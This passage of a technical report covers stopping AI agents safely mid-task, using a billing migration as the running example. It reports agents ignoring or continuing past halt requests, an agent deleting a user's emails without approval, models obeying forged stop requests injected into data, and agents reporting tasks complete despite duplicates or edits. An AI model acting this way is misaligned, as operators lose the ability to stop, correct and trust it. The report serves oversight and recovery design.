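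The planner has to apply the limit to all the agents as a group. Suppose the company adds a second cancelling agent, and each one stays within its own limit of 300. Together they can leave 600 customers without a schedule, which would take the creating agent 120 seconds to fix at the slower speed. The system has to keep a shared count of these customers and refuse the next cancellation when the count reaches 300. The stopping procedure also shouldn't depend entirely on the creating agent, since a fault in that agent may be the reason for the stop. Restoring the old schedules from a saved copy would be another way to fix the gaps.

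Automated driving research has a stricter version of this idea. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes software that pairs each intended manoeuvre with a fail-safe trajectory, a fallback path that ends in a safe state. Before the car starts the manoeuvre, the software checks the fallback against every movement that other road users could legally make. If the check fails, the car keeps to the last fallback that passed.

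Eide and Holt mention an older, related design, the Simplex architecture, which switches from a high-performance controller to a provably safe backup when the system leaves a verified range of conditions.

These methods depend on a model of how vehicles move and a set of traffic rules. A planner for agents rarely has anything as reliable, because another company's billing system may slow down, change or ignore a request. The planner can check the condition against documented limits and past behaviour, but this is much weaker than a proof. Even the car's guarantee depends on the car correctly perceiving its surroundings, which the Cruise taxi failed to do.

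However, the rule slows work down, and if too many steps need approval, people may start approving them without reading. Redesigning the job so that few steps need approval is often the better remedy.

### A billing job that can stop anywhere

Reversing the order of the billing migration, so that one agent creates each new schedule before another cancels the old one, would replace missed payments with double ones. Suppose the stop comes when the creating agent has reached customer 5,500 and the cancelling agent customer 5,000. Every customer has a schedule, but 500 have two, and both systems will charge them. About 17 customers a day will pay twice, about as many as would have missed a payment under the original order. The company can refund the extra payments, though some customers may have overdrawn their accounts by then.

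A better design makes each customer's move a single indivisible step. The company adds a record for each customer with one entry, "old" or "new", and both billing systems check it before taking a payment. One agent copies the customer's details, and another prepares the new schedule, which has no effect while the entry is "old". A third agent then changes the entry to "new". The database makes that change either completely or not at all, so the customer always has exactly one active schedule. The old schedule is inactive after the change, so deleting it can wait for weeks.

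Suppose a stop catches this version with 5,500 new schedules prepared and 5,000 customers switched.

| Design | Customers 5,001 to 5,500 | After three days stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel old, then create new | no active schedule | about 50 missed payments |
| Create new, then cancel old | two active schedules | about 50 double charges |
| One switch per customer | one active schedule, in the old system | no missed or double payments from the stop |

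The agents can now freeze at any moment without a wind-down for the payment schedules. Some customers may still be waiting for their email, which is tolerable. An unanswered request also matters less, because if the harness gets no reply about whether customer 5,001 has switched, either state is safe and a person can check by reading one record.

A customer could still be charged twice if the old system reads "old" and starts taking a payment just before the entry changes, and the new system then reads "new" and takes the same payment. The company can avoid this by never switching customers on their due date, which holds back about 333 of the 10,000 on any given day. If the company can't change the old billing system to check the record, an agent can instead cancel and recreate the schedule for one customer at a time. A stop would then leave at most one customer per agent without a schedule,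 instead of 500.

The shared record is also a new dependency, and it can fail. If a billing system cannot read the record, it should hold the payment until it can, because a late charge is easier to correct than a duplicate. The company then needs to know how long the record has been unavailable, since each day of waiting would delay payments from about 333 customers.

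## Finishing, undoing or holding partial work

The billing design with one switch per customer works because a database can make a change either completely or not at all. Databases have done this for decades, and their methods are a good starting point for stopping agents. But the guarantee gets weaker when a job involves systems owned by different companies.

### Transactions and the write-ahead log

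A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies either all together or not at all. If both payment schedules were in the same database, a single transaction could delete customer 5,001's old schedule and add the new one. A crash between the two changes would leave the customer on the old schedule.

The database does this with a write-ahead log, a file in which it records each change, with the old and new values, before altering the stored data. Once all of a transaction's changes are in the log, the database adds an entry that commits the transaction. After a crash, it reads the log, repeats any committed changes that had not reached the stored data, and uses the old values to reverse changes from any transaction without a commit entry.

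A harness can keep a similar log for its agents. Before it asks the new billing system to create a schedule for customer 5,001, it records what it is about to do, and it records the reply when it arrives. If someone kills the harness between those two entries, the log shows the planned action but no reply, so whoever cleans up knows to check whether the schedule was created. Unlike a database, the harness can't reverse the change from its log alone, because the schedule is in another system.

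### Two-phase commit and the missing coordinator

Two-phase commit extends a transaction across several databases. In the first phase, a coordinating program asks each database to prepare. A database that can do so writes its changes to its log, locks the affected records and votes yes. Otherwise, it votes no. A database that votes yes must be able to commit later, even if it crashes in the meantime. In the second phase, the coordinator tells every database to commit if all of them voted yes, and to abort if any voted no.

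Suppose the coordinator stops between the phases, so both billing systems have voted yes on moving customer 5,001 but receive no further instruction. The old system can't safely commit, because the new one may have voted no. It can't safely abort either, because the coordinator may already have sent the new one a commit instruction. Both systems keep the customer's records locked until the coordinator returns or an administrator intervenes.

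If an orchestrator is the coordinator, an emergency stop that kills it could freeze records in every system involved. Running the coordinator outside the group of agents, with its own log, is safer because a replacement can then complete the second phase.

Most agents can't use two-phase commit. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't support it, and that no software built on top of those services can supply the missing guarantee.

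### Sagas and compensating actions

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser method in *Sagas* (1987). A saga divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action that cancels its effect. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. It can also try to continue from where it stopped.

For one customer in the original billing migration, the pairs might look like this.

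| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the customer's record | delete the copy | nothing of importance |
| Cancel the old schedule | recreate it from saved details | any payment missed in between |
| Create the new schedule | cancel it | any payment already taken, which needs a refund |
| Email the customer | send a correction | the first email |

Undoing the steps in reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The new schedule uses the copied record, so deleting the copy first would leave a schedule attached to a customer whom the new system can't find.

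Unlike a transaction, a saga leaves its intermediate states visible. A customer who logs in after the second step will see no schedule and may pay by hand. Recreating the schedule then risks a second charge, even if the compensating action works. The compensating action may also fail, for example if the old billing system refuses to recreate a schedule because the customer's card has expired.

SagaLLM, a 2025 system, applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), it relies on the model to identify the compensating action for each tool call and the information that action needs, and the model may get either wrong. The job's designer can write and test the compensating actions before the job starts, so that errors can be found before a stop requires those actions.

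It also helps to keep the unit of work small. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as a bounded piece of an agent's work that commits only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the intermediate effects. For the billing migration, the natural unit is one customer. If all 10,000 customers were one unit, a stop near the end would put thousands of finished moves in doubt.

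Sending an email can't be undone, so some newer systems delay such actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outgoing actions in an outbox until the transaction commits, so a stop before then can discard them. Atomix also holds emails back, but lets reversible actions such as hotel bookings go ahead immediately. If the job aborts, it drops the waiting emails and cancels the bookings.

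Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, 100 for each of five reasons for aborting a job. Atomix sent none of them, while a saga sent 400. The saga's 80 per cent failure rate partly reflects the choice of reasons, since it failed in four of the five cases. But when the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, Atomix sent 300. Its protection therefore depends on someone describing each tool correctly. If a job's second email fails after the first has gone, Atomix can only record what happened.

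The researchers also measured recovery in a simulated retail service, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and injecting faults into tool calls at a rate of 30 per cent. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent) without duplicates or leftover effects. Restarting from a checkpoint did about as well, with 16 (53 per cent), while the other methods, including sagas, managed between 0 and 7 per cent. Atomix added only microseconds to each call. Even Atomix left 13 tasks without a clean result, but the researchers chose a high fault rate to stress the systems, so these figures don't predict performance in everyday use.

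### Why an unanswered call is unknown

If the harness gets no reply about customer 5,001, the request or the reply may have been lost, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. The harness therefore can't assume that the call failed or that it succeeded.

Checking first helps, but it cannot remove the doubt. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this for services that offer no way to recognise a repeated request. Suppose the harness looks for the schedule, finds nothing and resends the request. If the first request was merely slow, it can still take effect afterwards. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem in general. Any rule that completes the job when the first request is lost has to resend it at some point. Until then, a sufficiently slow request looks the same as a lost one, so the rule will resend that too.

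A guaranteed time limit does solve the problem. Let Δ be the longest time a request can remain in progress, and λ the longest delay before a completed action appears in the service's listings. After waiting Δ + λ, the harness can trust an empty result. With Δ at 90 seconds and λ at 120 seconds, the wait would be 210 seconds, longer than the 60-second wind-down in the billing example. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

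An idempotency key is usually better. The sender attaches a unique label to each intended action, and a service that has already handled a request with that label returns the earlier result instead of acting again. The harness can repeat "create a schedule for customer 5,001" under the same key until it gets an answer. If the original request arrives late, it has no additional effect. The harness has to record the key before the first attempt, because the service would treat a retry with a new key as a new request. Keys can also expire, so a retry after a stop of several days may repeat the action.

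Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs. When a reply was lost but the agent could check what had happened, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs. When the request was still in progress, the same models duplicated it in 56 per cent. Offering a key for every action that changed something reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent. In 90 per cent of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so an agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did.

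Keys help only if the receiving service recognises them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 test workflows in pairs, once normally and once with a lost reply. The agents succeeded in 83.5 per cent of the normal runs, but they also succeeded after the lost reply in only 46.7 per cent of those cases. Retrying without keys caused duplicates in 53.3 per cent of trials. Adding keys reduced that only to 45.4 per cent, because just three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised them. Those three produced no duplicates. The main study used two small Llama models, so its rates may not apply to current leading models, although the researchers found a similar gap in commercial models.

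### A stopping procedure

The following procedure combines these methods. An ordinary program with its own narrow credentials should run it, so that recovery doesn't depend on the stopped agents.

1. Refuse new actions. The harness accepts no more tool calls from the agents and turns off automatic retries.
2. List the recorded intentions. The recovery program reads the log and finds every action that an agent started, along with its target, its key and any reply.
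3. Ask each outside system about the unanswered calls. If it confirms that an action took effect or can never take effect, the program records that result. If it finds nothing, the program waits out the guaranteed time limit and asks again. Without such a limit, it marks the call as unknown.
4. Classify each completed or uncertain step. A step is reversible if the program can restore the earlier state exactly, compensable if a new action can cancel most of its effect, and final if neither is possible.
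5. Choose what to do with each unit of work. Finish it if the remaining steps are safe, given the reason for the stop, and fit within the deadline. Otherwise undo it, if the necessary reversals are available and no unanswered call could interfere with them. If neither option is safe, hold the work where it is.
6. Carry out the choices. The program logs each new action before sending it and undoes dependent steps in reverse order. If one of these actions gets no reply, the program returns to the third step.
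7. Write a record of what remains, and give it to the person responsible.

Even if the job is in a stoppable state, the program should update the final record as it goes, because an operator may have to end the wind-down early.

The classification depends on when the stop happens. Cancelling a new payment schedule is easy before the first payment but requires a refund afterwards. A label attached to the tool in advance can't capture this, so the program has to check the current state.

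Holding work sometimes requires action. For customer 5,001, it might mean asking both billing systems to suspend payments until a person has checked which schedules exist. Doing nothing could lead to a missed payment, or to a double payment if someone later repairs the schedules carelessly.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a recovery controller with similar choices. It could request evidence from a service, wait, retry, compensate or hand the job to a person. In 37 simulated cases, a fixed set of rules brought 28 to a verifiably safe finish, the same number as a planner that searched several moves ahead. Both had a complete list of how each service might behave, which a real company would rarely have.

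Two small language models did much worse at making these choices. They reached a verified finish in 9 of 58 cases when given only the evidence, and in 30 when also given the planner's recommended next move. This supports leaving recovery to a conventional program when its designers understand the services well enough to write the rules.

Zhu and colleagues also say that a handover record should contain the requests, their known effects, the remaining uncertainties, the work still to do, the permitted next actions and the resources already used. For customer 5,001, an entry that someone who knew nothing about the migration could act on might read: "Old schedule cancelled at 2:02 p.m. New schedule requested at 2:03, no reply. May have one schedule or none. Do not restore the old one until this is settled. Next payment due Thursday."

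### Repairing the 500 stranded customers

The company can repair the gap at customers 5,001 to 5,500 in the original migration by creating the missing new schedules or restoring the old ones.

To finish the work, the recovery program first repeats the unanswered request for customer 5,001 with its original key, so the customer ends up with one new schedule whether or not the first attempt worked. The program then creates schedules for the other 499 customers. If the new system doesn't accept keys, the program can create those 499 schedules and hold customer 5,001 for a person to check.

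If the creating agent had been entering wrong amounts, the program would need a reliable source for the correct amounts, and it might be safer to undo the partial work.

To restore the old schedules, the program needs the amount, date and payment details of each one. The cancelling agent's harness should have saved these before the agent cancelled anything. For 499 customers, the program recreates the schedule from the saved details. Customer 5,001 needs more care, because the request for a new schedule might still take effect after the program restores the old one, and both systems would then charge the customer.

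The safest way to undo this move is to finish it first. The program repeats the request under the same key until the new system confirms the schedule. The program then cancels that schedule before restoring the old one. While the key remains valid, a late copy of the request can't create another schedule.

The next table compares the results, excluding any unanswered calls. Its last row shows what would happen if the company abandoned the migration and moved everyone back.

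| Choice | On a new schedule | On an old schedule | No schedule | Moved but not told | Told of a move since reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Finish the 500 | 5,500 | 4,500 | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| Restore the 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Move everyone back | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,800 |

Neither repair changes the 4,800 emails, which remain accurate because every customer who received one has moved. If the emails contained a mistake, it would still be in customers' inboxes.

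Moving everyone back would make all 4,800 emails false. It would also take 10,500 actions, or about 17 and a half minutes at 10 a second, compared with 50 seconds for either repair. Some customers may have entered a new card in the new system in response to the email. Even a perfect restoration of their old schedules from saved details would undo that change by bringing back the old card, so the recovery program would have to compare the two records first.

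Restoring or creating a schedule covers only later payments. The company has to separately collect any payments that customers missed while the group was stopped.

The other agents may also have unanswered calls. The cancelling agent could have sent a request for customer 5,501, which would add another person to the stranded group if it took effect. The emailing agent may not know whether customer 4,801 got a message. The company might just send that email again, since a duplicate announcement does little harm, but the same reasoning would be wrong for a payment.

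### Checkpoints and rollback for agents

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that the system can return to later. Many agent frameworks save the conversation and the agent's progress, and some also save its files and running programs. Restoring such a checkpoint could take the cancelling agent back to a point before it cancelled the 500 schedules, but the schedules would still be gone and the agent would have no record of cancelling them.

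In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with statepoints, which cover both an agent's local state and the changes it has made to remote services. To save a statepoint, Planarian blocks new tool calls and waits for current ones to finish. It then freezes the agent's sandbox, saves the files and running programs, and records the current position in a log of remote calls. To roll back, it stops the sandbox, undoes remote changes made since the statepoint in reverse order, and restores the local state.

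Planarian saves the affected database rows in the same transaction that changes them. It refuses remote requests that it can't make reversible. Saving statepoints and rolling back added 1 to 3 per cent to the completion time of system and database administration tasks, which is little enough for routine use.

The remote part is still a prototype for SQL databases, the common type that stores data in tables. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, but in a live billing system, customers and staff would be. It would presumably refuse an email request, so the company would have to send its announcements some other way. Planarian adds an undo entry only after a remote request succeeds. If the reply were lost, a change might have no entry, and the stopping procedure would need to check for it separately.

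*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can call a rollback tool when it thinks it has gone wrong. The call triggers a review by a language model, which decides whether to continue or go back. If it chooses to go back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the cause of the failure. The system keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt but discards claims about the current state of the world. The system raised average success rates on long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points.

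Separating the request from the decision is a good precaution, but a rollback could still erase a stop order. It returns the agent's working context to an earlier point, so an order that arrived only as a message in that context could be lost. The harness should keep the order somewhere a rollback doesn't affect.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply the same reasoning to approvals. If a person approves one payment and the agent then rolls back, the restored agent may use the approval again. They recommend storing approvals, and a count of their uses, outside the prompt. They also say a complete rollback has to cover the outside environment, the working context, the session history, any long-term memory and the model server's cache.

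It is easy to overlook the model server's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text so that the server doesn't have to repeat the work for each new request. If an application deletes part of a conversation but keeps using the same cache, the deleted text can still affect the model's output. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this could change an important decision.

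Zhang and Yang gave models a task that involved sending a sensitive document to an approved recipient. An abandoned branch of the conversation named a different recipient, controlled by an attacker. The application deleted that branch and asked the model to complete the task. They compared a server that kept the old cache with one that rebuilt it from the remaining conversation. The model received the same new text in both cases.

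The document went to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with a rebuilt cache. The cases covered seven open-weight models, and the failures occurred in four of them. Deleted text that only named the other recipient, without giving an order, was enough in 7 of 21 cases. But Zhang and Yang planted the text, so the result doesn't show how often harmless leftovers would change a decision.

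The problem affects applications that reuse a session's cache after deleting part of the conversation, but not caches that reuse results only for text present in the new request. Zhang and Yang could not determine what commercial providers do behind their interfaces. A company that runs its own models can rebuild the cache from the approved record before restarting an agent, or restore a copy saved before the abandoned work began.

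## Making a stop take effect on one agent

Recovery can begin only once the agent has stopped taking new actions. An operator can send the agent a message asking it to stop, or the harness can refuse to carry out any more of its tool calls.

A stop message works only if the model reads it and responds by stopping. The harness usually delivers it with the next query, after the current tool call finishes. The model may then reply with another tool call, which an ordinary harness carries out. If the harness refuses tool calls, the stop doesn't depend on the model's reply.

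The agent that kept deleting emails in Liu's example belonged to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. In February 2026, Yue told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost that instruction during compaction, when software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. It then began clearing the inbox. In a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue told the agent that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host". Compaction, like a rollback, can remove a stop order from the conversation.

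### Six places to halt an agent

The table shows what a halt at each of Perez's six places leaves running, and who usually controls each place.

| Place | Effect of a halt | What can continue | Usual controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | no new output | instructions already issued | model provider |
| Tool interfaces | no access to a tool | the program, which may retry or use another tool | company running the agent |
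| Program's server | the program ends | requests already sent, or a new copy started elsewhere | that company or its cloud provider |
| Model's servers | no answers to queries | the program and its outstanding tool calls | model provider |
| Compute hardware | no access to processors | work on processors that someone already has | chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | the equipment goes off | effects on outside systems | utility or data centre |

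Suppose the company wants to stop only the cancelling agent in the billing migration. If the model stops producing output, the harness may still send cancellations that the model has already requested. If the company blocks the agent's usual access to the old billing system, the agent may still get in another way, such as through a script with its own password. Shutting down the agent's server ends the loop, but it also stops the harness from keeping records, and an automatic restart could bring the agent back on another machine.

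A halt by the model provider can affect far more people. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access did not fully return until 1 July. Any agent partway through a job on one of those models presumably lost the model with no chance to wind down.

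Control through the processors is still mostly a proposal. Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but not what the chips do afterwards. Researchers have suggested chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews a licence.

For a single agent, the tool interfaces are usually the best place to start. The company controls them, other users of the model notice nothing, and the harness keeps running to record replies and clean up. The program's server is a better choice if the harness is faulty or an intruder has taken it over.

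### What happened when a server asked agents to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam proposes the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that a server can send to an agent. The server can use one form to ask the agent not to start, and another, called a halt, to ask it to stop midway. An agent that receives a halt must issue no further commands, except the minimal step needed to leave the system in a safe state. It must not treat unfinished work as a reason to continue.

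Munirathinam tested the halt on agents doing a routine server check. Each agent had to look up the server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. The task was read-only, so stopping partway could do no damage. After its first or second command, the agent received a halt either as a message in the conversation or as extra text in the command's output.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of the 40 runs. They acknowledged the halt in all 20 runs where it came as a message, and in none of the 20 where it came in the output. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the job. Agents that acknowledged the halt tended to finish the check and then mention that someone had asked them to stop.

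Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, even though the halt came in the command's output. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of its 20 runs.

The models behaved differently when the server sent a request not to start. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs, while Gemini withdrew in 11 of 20. A company therefore can't assume that a model that obeys a "keep out" notice will also stop mid-task.

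Munirathinam then added an interceptor to the harness. It scanned every tool result for the halt line and ended the loop as soon as the line appeared. In a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped the agent in all 120 runs. When the same models received only the request, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23 per cent). Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28, so the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs.

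The perfect score follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn after the loop ends. It confirms that the code worked with six real models, but it doesn't measure their willingness to stop. The interceptor also never ended a run by mistake in 60 trials without a halt, but none of those trials included a forged halt. An attacker who could put the halt line into a file or web page that the agent reads could presumably stop the agent.

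### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the other models in those experiments are also old. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They took recorded conversations in which an agent was working on a software task, cut each one at a chosen point and inserted a request to stop. They tested each model on 150 tasks, with six wordings of the request and ten cutting points, for 63,000 tests in total.

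In the main tests, the model could have the harness check a digital signature showing that the request came from its trusted operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers.

In a smaller set of tests, the researchers removed the signature check, and non-compliance rose sharply for most models. In another set, also without the check, they hid a false stop request in data the agent was reading, and the correct response was to ignore it. The table gives results for the command-line tasks.

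| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

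When models had no way to check who sent a stop request, those that obeyed real requests most often also tended to obey false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both, while Qwen ignored every false request and nearly half of the real ones. *The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tension in a simpler test, where a user told a model either to act and accept a lower payoff or to wait and give up a higher one. Seven of the twelve models mostly followed both instructions. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 would wait when told to but refuse to act for a lower payoff.

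A signature doesn't guarantee that a model will stop, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. In the developer sessions, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after the model had successfully checked the request. Some failures were closer to confusion than refusal. In about 18 per cent of the non-compliant replies from those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

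The wording of the request also affected compliance. In the tests without signatures, models complied least often when the request said that they had used 95 per cent of their token budget, the amount of text they may process. Kimi K3 responded to one such request, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A company that stops an agent because of its budget might therefore do better to leave that reason out of the request.

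Without signatures, 77 per cent of the non-compliant replies continued the task without refusing or asking for more time. An operator who watched only for refusals would miss these replies.

These figures are far better than GPT-4o's, but the tests were also easier in one respect because the main set gave models an explicit action for stopping. Biyani and colleagues recorded a model's reply at a single point, and on the two benchmarks the commands it issued were never run, so results from live agents could differ.

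*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) provides some related evidence on later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one data-analysis case, a failed check should have ended the work, but all 13 agents reported the failure and continued. When the instructions explicitly permitted stopping, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 stopped correctly and the others did not. This single case tested the agents' own judgement without an order from an operator, so it is weak evidence of how often these models would obey a halt.

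### Cancelling a step that is already running

A harness can enforce a stop without prompting the model, but it still has to handle whatever the agent is doing at that moment. AgentScope, a Python toolkit for building agents, has separate methods for running and paused agents. AgentScope's *Interrupt Agent* describes both.

If the agent is running, the application cancels the task that is waiting for the agent's reply. Python then raises a cancellation error inside the agent, which ends the current step. This cancellation is cooperative too, so a tool running a long calculation continues until the program next waits for something, such as a reply from a server.

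In AgentScope, an application stops an agent that is paused waiting for a person's approval or an outside tool by sending it an interrupt event. AgentScope then discards the pending state and gives each unanswered tool call a result marked as interrupted by the user. Every tool call in the conversation now has a matching result, so the agent can accept a new message.

An interrupt event has no effect on an agent that isn't paused. If a person approves a pending action just before the event arrives, the agent may already be running again. A stop command should therefore check the agent's state after sending the event and cancel the task if it is still running.

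The "interrupted" label describes only the conversation, so the harness should still log the call's outcome as unknown.

### Withdrawing authority from an old version

Ending the agent's loop doesn't necessarily end the model's work either. The server running the model queues output on its way to the application, so some output may already be in the queue when the application aborts a request. In *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), Zhang, Sharma and colleagues counted 170 tokens, or pieces of text, that arrived after an abort in 18 trials with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. This could matter if the late text completed a tool call and the harness was still accepting output.

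Zhang and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, built a system called RETIRE to prevent this. It gives each attempt at a task a version number and lets only the current version publish output. Suppose a coding agent is redesigning an interface when its user asks it to keep the old one. The harness tells the server to replace version 1 with version 2, and RETIRE makes the change in five stages:

1. Advance: version 2 becomes current, and the server rejects any further output from version 1, including text already in the queue.
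2. Fence: the server starts no new work for version 1 and brings its current work to a safe stopping point.
3. Align: the server finds the part of version 1's cache that matches the new conversation and checks that nothing can still alter it.
4. Resume: version 2 starts from that part of the cache.
5. Reclaim: the server frees version 1's remaining memory in the background.

The order matters because version 1 loses its authority before cleanup is finished. Its calculations may run a little longer, but their results can't reach the user. The third stage also guards against the problem Zhang and Yang found, in which deleted text survived in a reused cache.

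RETIRE let no obsolete tokens through in the tests. For one long prompt, it cut the time to close down the old work from 3.2 seconds to 0.13. The researchers also replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded interruptions to coding agents. The server delivered 40,499 tokens from abandoned versions with ordinary aborts and none with RETIRE, and the number of final versions that made progress rose from three of nine to all nine.

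A complete stop has no version 2, so it requires only withdrawing authority and cleaning up. A pause doesn't withdraw the version's authority, so the server would still accept its output. RETIRE covers only the model server and leaves outside actions to the harness. Outside services can refuse late requests by checking a similar rising number, called a fencing token.

### Agents that keep working from old assumptions

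An operator may want an agent to clean up before it stops. For example, telling the cancelling agent to restore the last 500 schedules would change its task partway through, and research on interrupted agents suggests that they often handle such changes badly.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on copies of websites, such as an online shop and a map service. They gave six models 165 tasks and changed the request about 60 per cent of the way through by adding, correcting or removing a detail. When the change added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 per cent of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23 per cent.

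In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's form, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey. A billing agent could make the same mistake if it accepted an order to restore schedules but still treated its old list of cancellations as work to do.

The success rates don't show how much harm the interruptions caused. The comparison runs never received the new information, and many of the tasks might have failed even if the agent had known everything from the start. The six models also have successors now.

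Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models while they were reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. Performance fell by up to 60 per cent when new information arrived late. When asked to answer faster, some models abandoned their reasoning and immediately gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call panic. Panic accounted for over 90 per cent of the new errors when the request came 30 per cent of the way through. When the researchers cut off the reasoning, some models continued it inside their answers, which grew up to ten times longer.

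The main results come from fairly small open-weight models solving single problems without tools. Adding a short passage to the prompt restored accuracy after updates on the easier mathematics problems, but not fully on the harder ones. Still, the panic result is a reason to be careful with messages such as "you have 60 seconds to finish". The deadline is necessary, but the harness can enforce it without telling the model.

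### A wind-down prepared in advance

An enforced stop is dependable, but it halts the agent regardless of what the job still needs, such as schedules for the 500 stranded customers. The agent's context may contain everything needed to help them, but the agent may not comply or may get the repair wrong.

Munirathinam suggests sending the request first and relying on the interceptor to stop the agent. This is reasonable when a few more actions would do no harm, but the agent keeps its full access while the operator waits for it to respond. If the creating agent had already stopped and the cancelling agent continued at 10 cancellations a second for 10 seconds after the request, another 100 customers would lose their schedules.

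The harness could instead stop the agent immediately and carry out a wind-down that the job's designer had prepared. Before it allows any step that would leave work unfinished, it saves the actions needed to finish or undo that work. When the cancelling agent asks to remove customer 5,001's old schedule, the harness first saves one action that would create the new schedule and another that would restore the old one. It takes the amounts from the old billing system, so an agent's error can't affect them. If it can't prepare both actions, it refuses the cancellation.

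The harness removes each customer from its list once the new schedule exists. When the stop comes, the list contains the 500 customers who need help, and the harness can act without asking the agent who they are.

The reason for the stop determines which action to use. The Recuse Signal already has standard codes for several of these reasons, and the company could assign an action to each code before the job starts.

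| Reason code | Prepared response in the billing migration |
|---|---|
| Budget exceeded | create the missing new schedules |
| Anomaly, such as wrong amounts | restore the old schedules |
| Compromise suspected | change nothing until a person has checked the list |

Holding everything is the cautious response to a suspected break-in, because an intruder may have altered the list. Someone would need to check the list quickly, though, because customers would be missing payments in the meantime.

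The harness should accept stop orders only through a channel that the agent can't write to, and it should verify each order's signature itself. The model then doesn't have to judge whether an order is genuine, and a fake order in a web page has no effect on the harness.

A stop order can also arrive just after the harness has checked for one and found none, when it is about to send a tool call such as a cancellation. The cancellation could then go out after the harness has reported that the agent has stopped. To prevent this, the harness should check for a stop order and log the tool call in one indivisible operation. Each call then either appears in the log before the stop, so that the recovery program can check it, or never goes out.

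After the agent has lost its tools, the harness can still ask the model what it was about to do and whether it had noticed anything unusual, then add the answer to the handover record. The model might mention that several customers seemed to have two accounts. Nobody should rely on the answer without checking it. In one set of programming exercises in *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still edited the code in 71.7 per cent of the turns in which it said it was stopping.

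Preparation is harder for open-ended work such as coding, because nobody can list in advance every step the agent might take. A general wind-down procedure could still save the agent's unfinished edits separately and restore the last version that passed its tests. Before a riskier step, such as changing a live database, the agent could propose how to undo it, and the harness or a person could check the proposal. Rejecting a bad plan would delay the step, but that is safer than having the agent make a plan during an emergency, when a mistake could damage the database.

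The design also depends on every action passing through the harness, so refusing tool calls won't stop a background program that the agent started earlier.

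## Reaching every agent and every piece of delegated work

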